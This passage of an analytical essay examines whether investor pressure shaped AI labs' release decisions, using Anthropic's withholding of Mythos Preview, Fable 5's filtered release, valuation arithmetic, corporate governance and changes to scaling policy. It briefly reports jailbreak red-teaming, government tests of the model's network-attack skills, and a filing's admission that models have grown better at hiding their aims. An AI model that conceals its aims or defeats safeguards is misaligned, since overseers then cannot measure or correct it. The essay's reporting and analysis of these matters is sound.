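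Anthropic held the model back voluntarily. According to a footnote in the system card, the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on catastrophic risk. Because those rules did not require the decision, managers could also have taken commercial reasons into account.

### What outsiders found

The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model's hacking skills. The model succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could do before April 2025. It was also the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute estimated that a person would need 20 hours for this attack. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

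The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether the model could break into a well-defended system. A newer version did better in May, completing the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

These tests confirm that the model was a real advance in hacking. They don't show how much damage a general release would have done, which also depends on how many criminals would have used the model and how fast companies would have repaired their software.

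### The release of Claude Fable 5

On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release needed safeguards that it and, to its knowledge, all other AI developers had "yet to develop". Seven days later it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a newer model of the same class.

Classifiers check each request to Fable 5. If a request concerns hacking, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It had paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a general method of defeating the safeguards, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. The AI Security Institute made some progress towards finding one in a short test. Approved security organisations could use the same underlying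 model with fewer restrictions, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

Anthropic's two statements in June are hard to reconcile. Customers had tried Fable 5 before its launch, so preparations were probably well advanced by 2 June. Anthropic may have meant that it still lacked safeguards that were both strong and precise, a combination it called a major challenge. The safeguards it launched with were strong but imprecise. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's models, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and that the filters would catch some legitimate scientific work (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

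Anthropic wrote that it had accepted overly broad filters so that it could release the model as soon as possible. As a result, ordinary users got a weaker model's answers to some harmless questions. This is a milder form of release pressure than skipping tests.

Fable 5 was at first available for only three days. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The government withdrew the order on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Anthropic did not choose this interruption, so it is not evidence of why the company had held back Mythos Preview.

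### Was it caution?

Several independent writers accepted Anthropic's explanation. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, the software developer Simon Willison found the security risks credible and thought extra time for trusted teams was a reasonable trade-off. Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos* that a general release would have given attackers ways into essentially all the world's software. The institute's tests support the more limited claim that attackers could have used the model against small, poorly defended companies, which would still have been a good reason to wait.

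Amodei said withholding the model had hurt Anthropic commercially, according to a summary of *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), his interview with Emily Chang of Bloomberg. If he is right, the decision looks more like caution and less like a sales tactic. But he had an interest in saying so, and the summary gives no figure for the loss.

The nine-week delay gave defenders some time. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but Anthropic acknowledged that checking and repairing them had become the slow part. Most were still unfixed, so Anthropic had to rely on the new filters to justify the June release.

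### Was it a shortage of computing power?

Nolan (2026) reported in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* that Richard Whaling, the lead researcher at the security start-up Charlemagne Labs, shared Anthropic's concerns about misuse. But Whaling suspected the company also held the model back because it probably lacked the chips to serve such a large model to everyone.

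The prices fit his explanation. Mythos Preview cost five times as much as an Opus model, which suggests that it was expensive to run. Fable 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, but Anthropic still included it in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks. The company planned to make it a standard part of those subscriptions again once it had enough capacity.

Amodei told Chang that Anthropic had not bought too little computing power "by any reasonable standard". He said the company had planned for tenfold growth in a year and that its sales had more than tripled in the first quarter alone. He was defending the company's planning, but his answer also implies that demand had exceeded its supply of chips.

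The $100m of free use doesn't show that Anthropic had chips to spare. At its run rate of $30bn a year, $100m is little more than one day's sales, and the partners would use it over several months.

A shortage of chips alone would not explain why Anthropic refused ordinary business customers, however, because a company with too little of a product can raise the price or start a waiting list. Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview to any business willing to pay $125 per million output tokens, and that price would have kept demand down. The shortage better explains why Anthropic could afford to wait. Serving Mythos Preview would have taken chips away from Opus customers, so Anthropic gave up less revenue by waiting than a lab with idle chips would have.

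### Was it publicity?

Paulo Shakarian, a professor of artificial intelligence at Syracuse University, saw Project Glasswing as both a responsible safety measure and good brand-building. He told Nolan that working closely with other companies "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world". These officers approve large purchases of AI.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, was much harsher. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, written after the release of Fable 5, he described a routine of "Scare, hype, release". He pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen sharply after the warnings, and that the model was no longer considered too dangerous once Anthropic had added some guardrails. The education company DeepLearning.AI took a middle position in *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, writing that the caution might be justified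 but had elements of a publicity stunt. It added that Anthropic had little to lose by waiting while its model was ahead of its competitors'.

The quick release is weaker evidence of a publicity campaign than Marcus suggests, because a real safety delay would also end in a release. Anthropic said in April that it hoped to offer models of this class widely once it had better safeguards, and then did so. It matters more whether the new safeguards worked, and outside testing suggests that they were at least much stronger than before.

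Anthropic also had reasons to announce the model that were unrelated to investors. A leak had already revealed the model's existence in March, and Anthropic would have struggled to recruit more than 50 organisations to a security project in secret. It could have impressed investors by showing them the model in private. Four of its backers, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had access as launch partners, although for security work and not to judge an investment. The price that Amazon and Google paid later that month doesn't show whether the model impressed them, because their deals also included supplying chips.

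These explanations are compatible. Anthropic could have feared misuse, lacked the chips for a wide release, and known that the announcement would impress customers and investors. The evidence for caution is strongest, because outsiders confirmed the danger. The evidence for a chip shortage is nearly as strong, since Anthropic rationed Fable 5. The publicity was useful, but nobody has shown that Anthropic held the model back to get it.

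### Did Mythos raise the valuation?

Investors valued Anthropic at $380bn in February and $965bn in May. The company announced Mythos Preview between the two valuations, in April, but its sales also rose sharply over that period. According to Nolan, its run rate grew by 58% in March alone, before the announcement.

In February, investors valued Anthropic at about 27 times its run rate. The table shows what the company would have been worth if that ratio had not changed, and so how much of the higher valuation sales could explain.

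| Date in 2026 | Run rate | Valuation at February's ratio | What investors paid or offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | $14bn | $380bn | $380bn |
| Early April | $30bn | $814bn | More than $800bn, in offers reported later that month |
| May | $47bn | $1,276bn | $965bn |

Anthropic's sales by early April were enough to justify the offers valuing it at more than $800bn. In May, investors valued the company at about $310bn less than February's ratio of valuation to sales would imply. By this calculation, sales alone could explain both valuations, without any effect from Mythos Preview.

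Anthropic's valuation of about 21 times its run rate in May doesn't prove that the Mythos Preview announcement had no effect, because investors usually pay a lower multiple of sales as a company gets bigger. If, for example, they would have paid 18 times without the announcement, it added roughly $120bn, but nobody knows what the multiple would have been.

Publicity could also have raised the valuation through sales. A company that read about Mythos Preview might have signed up for Opus, and its spending would count as revenue growth in the table. Such sales could have contributed to the growth from $30bn to $47bn after the announcement, but hardly to the earlier growth from $14bn to $30bn.

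Better evidence would come from written offers. If an investor made one offer before the March leak and another after 7 April, a researcher could compare the price per dollar of forecast revenue in each. A higher price in the second offer would suggest that the model itself had impressed the investor, particularly if other AI companies' prices had not risen in the meantime. Trades in Anthropic's private shares could provide a similar test:

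effect of the announcement = change in Anthropic's share price − change in similar companies' share prices

But private shares rarely trade, and the $30bn run rate was public by 10 April, so a price rise that week could reflect either piece of news. An investor's internal memo that put a value on Mythos Preview would be more informative.

Even proof of an effect on the valuation wouldn't show why Anthropic held the model back. To establish that, a researcher would need the company's own records from February to April, including any plan to sell the model widely and the reason for dropping that plan.

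### GPT-2 and Microsoft's billion

Marcus and DeepLearning.AI both compared the announcement to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, a model that writes text. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full version, saying people might use it to produce spam and disinformation. It released a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later helped found Anthropic, worked on the GPT-2 announcement.

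Microsoft invested $1bn in OpenAI in July 2019, while the two largest versions of GPT-2 were still unreleased. This shows that an investor was willing to pay a large sum without a full public release. In March, OpenAI had also created a company that could take investors' money, so the GPT-2 announcement came at a convenient time for fundraising.

The order of events doesn't show that withholding GPT-2 attracted Microsoft. The best evidence of Microsoft's motive is a June 2019 email from Kevin Scott, its technology chief, to Satya Nadella and Bill Gates. The email became public in the US government's antitrust case against Google. In it, Scott worried that Microsoft was years behind its competitors in large-scale machine learning. He wanted capabilities that Microsoft lacked, and OpenAI could have demonstrated them whether or not it published GPT-2.

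The two cases also differ in ways that matter for the publicity explanation. OpenAI had no way to sell GPT-2 in 2019, so it lost no revenue by waiting, while Anthropic had thousands of business customers who might have paid for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had also already seen Mythos Preview break into software, whereas OpenAI was acting on fears about what people might do with GPT-2. Mowshowitz called OpenAI's decision a general precaution that was reasonable at the time, although GPT-2 turned out to be harmless.

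### Pressure to announce

If investors reward abilities that a lab can demonstrate, fundraising creates pressure to announce a model, but not necessarily to release it. A lab can announce a model and still spend months testing it before releasing it to the public.

In signalling theory, an announcement should persuade nobody if a weak lab can make the same one, and any lab can claim that its best model is too dangerous to sell. Anthropic's claim was easier to believe because outsiders could check it. The AI Security Institute tested the model, and developers confirmed some of the flaws by repairing them. For flaws that remained secret, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, or digital fingerprints, so that it could later prove it had known about them.

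The invented lab from the discussion of staged financing shows how this could reduce release pressure. Launching early raises its chance of closing a round from 60% to 80%, which is worth $1bn to the owners and outweighs the $0.4bn cost of skipping its own tests. Now suppose the lab could raise the chance to 75% by announcing the model and having trusted outsiders test it. Launching early would then add only 5 points, worth $0.25bn. That is less than the cost of skipping its own tests, so the lab would finish them first.

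If investors don't believe the announcement, it might raise the chance to only 62%. A launch would then add 18 percentage points, worth $0.9bn, and the lab would again skip the tests. Trusted outside testers can therefore weaken the financial case for an early launch, even if they have no power to stop one.

Pressure to announce a model has its own risks. A lab might choose the most flattering benchmarks, exaggerate a danger to make the model sound powerful, or hurry the model into use by its own staff. Anthropic gave its employees Mythos Preview after a one-day check, six weeks before announcing it. It admitted in the system card that, late in its testing, it had found mistakes that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities.

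An announcement can also push rivals to move faster. By 10 April, OpenAI was reportedly about to finish a new model and planning a similarly restricted release of a separate security product. If a lab responds to a competitor's announcement by launching a model to the public, the pressure on the competitor to announce has contributed to that launch.

### When holding back stops paying

A withheld model brings in little revenue, and revenue is most of what investors in the big labs pay for. Suppose investors value a lab at a multiple of its annual sales, and that releasing the model would raise those sales by a fraction *g*. Holding it back gives the higher valuation only if

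*k*ᵥ / *k*ᵣ > 1 + *g*

where *k*ᵥ is the multiple investors pay if the lab withholds the model and *k*ᵣ is the multiple they pay if it releases it. If a release would add 10% to sales, withholding has to raise the multiple by more than 10%. For Anthropic in May, 10% of the valuation was nearly $100bn. The hurdle is lower if investors expect the release within months, because they will already have counted some of the future sales.

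This condition is easiest to meet when a lab is short of chips, because a release could then add few sales and *g* is close to zero. It gets harder to meet as new chips arrive, so Anthropic's April deals for more computing power made a wide release more attractive. Its safeguards were improving at about the same time, and we can't tell from the release date which mattered more.

Holding a model back also stops raising a lab's valuation when rivals catch up, because investors won't pay extra for an ability that several labs have. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. By May, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had both "substantially exceeded" the AI Security Institute's forecast for hacking ability, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Once customers can buy a similar model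 elsewhere, a lab that waits may lose existing sales.

By September Anthropic was in a weaker position. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had impressed customers, and Anthropic's growth was slowing as its IPO approached. Three sources said Anthropic was considering a new release to counter OpenAI's momentum, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). Amodei had just called for the whole industry to slow down. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three days after the report, although the sources may have meant a different model. The sources gave competition as the reason for the launch, but the coming share sale gave Anthropic another reason to avoid looking as if it was falling behind.

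## What shields a release decision from investors?

A manager who wants to delay a model's release needs enough cash in reserve to wait and enough authority to withstand objections. The company's legal structure and published safety rules may provide that authority.

### Cash and commitments

Anthropic raised about $141bn before its IPO and still had about $131bn in hand, by Mowshowitz's count. The IPO brought in more than its initial total because the banks that ran it used their option to buy another 147 million shares, as Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November, and seven technology companies bought $26bn of shares privately at the same time. Anthropic expects to keep about $117bn after fees, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). That brings its total to about $249bn, including the cash it held at the end of September.

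Google and AMD had already promised $12.5bn of this money on certain conditions, so their remaining promises shrank by the same amount. But Anthropic no longer has to meet any conditions to get that $12.5bn.

Reports of how much Anthropic has promised to spend range from $475bn to about $900bn, because they count different things and the total grew as the IPO approached. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) uses the filing of 26 October, as does Mowshowitz. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) uses the amendment of 2 November, and Zinner uses the final prospectus.

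| Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| At least $475bn | Cloud computing only | Kahn |
| Up to $750bn | Cloud computing and chip leases | Kahn |
| About $800bn | All computing commitments, in October | Mowshowitz |
| $895.4bn | All purchases and leases, in early November | Rijo |
| About $900bn | The same, in the final prospectus | Zinner |
| $70.7bn | The part due in the 12 months after 30 September | Zinner |

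The totals don't show whether Anthropic needs new investors soon. That depends on what it must pay in a given period:

new money needed = payments due + other costs − revenue − cash

If the result is negative, Anthropic can wait. It has $70.7bn in payments due in the year to September 2027. Even if it sold nothing, its $249bn would cover them and leave $178bn for staff and other costs. Those payments determine its current need for money, so that need isn't urgent.

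Anthropic will pay the larger total over about two decades, and it owes much of the money whether or not it uses the computers. Its customers are much less committed. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had signed contracts for only about $10.8bn of future services. Kahn reported that Anthropic told investors it must "expand revenue rapidly" to pay what it owes. If that growth depends on better models, the commitments create pressure to release them even when no funding round is due.

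Anthropic can postpone paying up to $42bn of chip rent by covering it with loan notes from Broadcom, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Postponing is expensive because the interest is normally 9% a year and adds to the debt.

In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) suggests that a lab's finance chief should work out the cost of a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch. If the delayed model would have raised Anthropic's sales by 10%, a 90-day delay would cost about $2bn at the company's run rate of $81bn, or less than 1% of its cash. Anthropic can easily afford that, though not the lost sales from falling behind for years.

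OpenAI, whose finances are much tighter, still cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. A lab without a large reserve can therefore delay a model, but it takes a bigger risk.

### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025.

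Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, where this form mainly protects directors from shareholders. A court will normally accept how directors balanced the competing interests if they were well informed, had no personal stake and made a choice a sensible person could have made. A shareholder who sued over a delayed launch would probably lose.

The same rule protects directors who launch early. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they must own at least 2% of the company, or $2m of shares if it is listed. A person harmed by a model can't sue on this basis and would have to bring an ordinary lawsuit.

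Directors of ordinary companies also have wide discretion, and they can defend a delay by arguing that a faulty model would hurt the business. The special legal form therefore makes the most difference when a delay would help the public but never benefit the company. No court seems to have ruled on such a case at an AI lab.

Investors may pay less for shares in a company that can put other goals before profit, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June. If there was such a discount, Anthropic still sold its shares above the planned price range.

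### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of share, according to its filing (Zinner and Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
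| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few matters only | No |

Shareholders elect the other three directors by general vote, so the founders can choose those directors as long as most founders agree. If they don't, the votes of the founders' share are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The founders' share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

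An investment fund that dislikes a delay can't vote Amodei out. But in Stein's model, managers feel pressure because they want a high share price soon, and controlling the votes doesn't remove that motive. Each founder owns about 240 million shares, worth about $20bn at the IPO price, but has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which reduces what they personally gain from a higher price.

Investors don't seem to have suffered from this kind of control. Lichtenberg cites Ritter's figures showing that technology companies that listed with more than one share class since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class did slightly worse than comparable stocks. This may be because founders of the most promising companies are better placed to demand control. Still, the figures suggest that a lab can protect its managers from shareholders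 without driving investors away.

The trustees own no shares in Anthropic (Anthropic, 2026), so they have less reason than the founders to care about its share price. They also choose their own successors. In principle, they could elect a board majority willing to delay a model that the founders wanted to launch.

The trust's directors have not always had that majority. On 7 October, loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, that one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. During those months Anthropic filed for its IPO and launched Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Nobody has reported that the board split over any of these decisions.

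Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees own a lot of Anthropic's stock, so those who could help the founders overrule it would often gain from a higher share price. Sharma explains that outside shareholders can sue to enforce the trust's terms only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep holding them throughout the case. An investor who first bought shares in the IPO can't qualify before November 2027.

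There is no public record of the trust stopping or delaying a launch. Managers may avoid proposing launches the trust would oppose, or the trust may never have tried to block one, so this protection is still untested.

Control over votes also doesn't protect a lab from suppliers that fund it under contract. After the IPO, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, without general voting rights. But Google can make some of its promised funding depend on revenue targets, and $10bn of that funding is still to come. Zinner cautions that such rights don't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

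### The OpenAI Foundation

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the non-profit that controlled it became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the new company. The foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, so its control doesn't depend on the size of its stake. Its safety committee, led by Zico Kolter, can order OpenAI to halt a release.

OpenAI also agreed with Delaware's attorney general that its directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. This is stricter than the usual rule for public benefit corporations, whose directors may trade safety off against profit. However, nearly all of the foundation's first directors also sat on the company's board, so the same people had to protect the mission and run the business.

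The closest thing to a test came earlier, in November 2023, when the non-profit's board fired Altman, as it had full legal authority to do. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then threatened to leave, and investors pressed for his return. Employees had been expecting to sell some of their shares at a valuation of $86bn, and Altman's removal put the sale at risk. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board.

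That dispute was mainly about whether the directors could trust Altman, not about one launch, and many employees may have supported him for reasons other than money. But even a board that controls every vote can be forced to back down if the staff who build the models are ready to leave, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the same weakness.

The foundation's committee may have had a part in cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, but OpenAI's head of safety systems gave the public explanation. The cancellation is therefore not clear evidence that the foundation can stop a launch that managers want.

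### What Anthropic told investors

About 90 pages of Anthropic's prospectus concern risks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The company warned that safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors and reduce its growth. As an example, it said it had put off training a new model for more than a month while it improved its defences against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). It also wrote that its pre-release assessments may lead it to delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use.

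These warnings give the company some legal protection. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly so that investors can't later claim to have been misled. If Anthropic's share price falls because it delays a model, shareholders will find it hard to argue that they weren't warned.

But Anthropic wrote only that it *may* delay a model, and nothing in those passages obliges it to. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought the company was playing down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company that wants to sell shares has a reason to do that, and a public promise to give up revenue might have lowered the share price.

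Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing covers the dangers to shareholders at length and gives little space to dangers to everyone else. This is weak evidence of Anthropic's priorities, because a prospectus exists to inform investors. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic also admitted in the filing that its models have become better at hiding their aims, which may make their alignment, or how well they follow human intentions, harder to measure. If that happens, safety staff will find it harder to produce the evidence that would justify a costly delay.

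Some investors want more caution. Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, who helps oversee the city's pension investments, urged Anthropic to pause its IPO until it had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. Anthropic went ahead with the IPO. The voting rules prevent public shareholders from forcing either a launch or a delay.

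### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Such a promise can protect managers from investor pressure, because it lets them say that the company's rules leave them no choice.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without this promise. The company now publishes reports on the risks of its models, sets safety goals, and grades its own progress toward them. It kept a narrower promise to delay development if it believes both that it leads the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. According to Sharma, the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether its risk assessments and the plans based on them are adequate.

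Anthropic gave competition and the lack of regulation as its reasons. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that stopping while competitors continued would not have helped anyone. The company had hoped governments would turn promises like its own into rules for every lab, but the American government had moved towards faster development. It also said no company could meet some of the strictest requirements alone, such as protecting a model from theft by the best-equipped states.

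Critics point to Anthropic's fundraising. techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that investors valued Anthropic at about $4bn when it made the promise. Anthropic dropped the promise in the month it raised $30bn at a $380bn valuation.

These dates are weak evidence of investor pressure. Anthropic announced the funding round on 12 February, 12 days before it changed the policy, so investors had agreed to invest while the old promise was still in force. They may have known that a change was coming, but no document or witness has shown that they asked for one. Also in February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The company's valuation had risen in nearly every round since 2023, so a policy change in almost any month would have followed a large increase.

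Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who worked on the new policy, defended it in a personal essay. He argued that the company should commit to safety work it can do, not to requirements it could meet only by halting unilaterally. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed a draft of the policy. He told *Time* that he understood the change but worried that, without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

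Anthropic's explanation doesn't rule out financial pressure. If the company paused alone and its rivals overtook it, it would lose both its influence over how others build AI and the growth that investors had paid for. Anthropic could sincerely believe the argument about influence while benefiting from it financially.

Since February Anthropic has held back Mythos Preview, paused some training and delayed its next models, so dropping the promise didn't end delays. But managers chose each delay, and none came when the company was short of money. A binding promise would matter most at a lab that was running out of cash and whose managers wanted to launch.

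According to Rijo, Anthropic told investors in the November amendment that it "may imminently meet" the new policy's definition of greatly accelerated progress caused by AI, which would trigger extra safety rules. Anthropic would have to apply those rules while its shares trade every day, which would be a harder test of the policy.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's preparedness framework has allowed a similar retreat since April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed and that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it would announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

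The last condition limits a race to the bottom. OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival it is responding to, so it can't undercut that rival's safeguards and give the rival a reason to weaken them further. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. It doesn't appear to have announced any use of the clause, so nobody outside the company knows how strictly it would apply the conditions.

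Anthropic's new policy requires both the board and the trust to approve the risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other labs' systems already pose the risk. That gives people outside management a chance to object, whereas OpenAI's clause for the same situation relies more on publicity.

Investors can't trigger either provision just by wanting a model sooner. So when no rival has launched a comparable model, managers can in principle still cite either policy to resist fundraising pressure. But a strong rival launch is rarely more than a few weeks away, and a lab that wants to please investors could use one as its reason for releasing sooner.

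### The call for everyone to slow down

Anthropic confidentially filed for its IPO on 1 June 2026. Three days later, its research institute published *When AI Builds Itself*, which reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its software. The paper recommended that the world preserve "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* stresses the contrast between the filing and the paper, since Anthropic's valuation depended on AI continuing to improve.

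An essay like this seems a poor way to attract investors, because a real pause would hurt the growth they were paying for. But they may have thought a pause too unlikely for the recommendation to matter. The recommendation also required little of Anthropic, because the company didn't promise to slow down by itself. Anthropic took the same position in its October prospectus. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did, but wanted other measures to apply to the whole industry.

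A lab can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. Suppose two labs each value the added safety from slowing down at $0.5bn (the figures here are invented). A lab that slows down alone loses $1bn in sales to the other, but if both slow down, each loses only $0.2bn. Neither would slow down alone, but both would sign an agreement to slow down together.

A lab that never intended to slow down could make the same public call, knowing that no agreement was near. Anthropic also had a commercial reason not to slow down first. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the company said it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to speed up its own research. Its institute wanted the world to be able to pause that kind of progress.

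Anthropic's delays in the summer and in November show that it will sometimes unilaterally slow parts of its work to fix a specific problem, but it has not offered to fall behind its rivals indefinitely.

### Does a stock-market listing help?

A listed company can sell more shares when the price is favorable, and it keeps the money it already has if it misses a target. This greatly reduces *L*, the loss from a failed round in the earlier formula for an early launch.

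But a listed company has to publish its results every quarter. Suppose a new model would raise Anthropic's sales by 5%, and the company delays it by four weeks. At a run rate of $81bn, Anthropic would lose about $0.3bn, or 1.5% of a quarter's revenue. That is trivial next to its cash, but it could be enough to miss analysts' forecasts and cause a sharp fall in the share price, as happened to eBay. Staff also hold shares they can now hope to sell on the open market, which in Stein's model increases the pressure to keep the price up.

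Anthropic therefore faces pressure more like Google's. Its founders have enough votes to avoid dismissal after a bad quarter, and the company has enough cash to keep operating. But employees may still mind if the share price falls. On the day trading began, Amodei said that Anthropic would not let business or political pressure set the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes. The November hold on new models falls in the company's first quarter on the stock market, so the response to its next results should give an early indication of how investors treat a lab that delays releases.

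OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027 and still depends on private funding rounds. It doesn't have to publish bad quarterly results, but prospective investors can demand to see its accounts. A later listing may also delay Amazon's conditional $35bn investment. The coming IPO already gives OpenAI's managers a reason to make the company look strong.

The postponement could also mean that OpenAI is under less pressure than it seems, because a company about to run out of money would probably list at whatever price it could get. But OpenAI may have waited because it expected a poor price. If the need for money leads labs to cut tests, OpenAI is likely to cut more tests than Anthropic in the months before it lists, and the difference is likely to shrink once it has the money.
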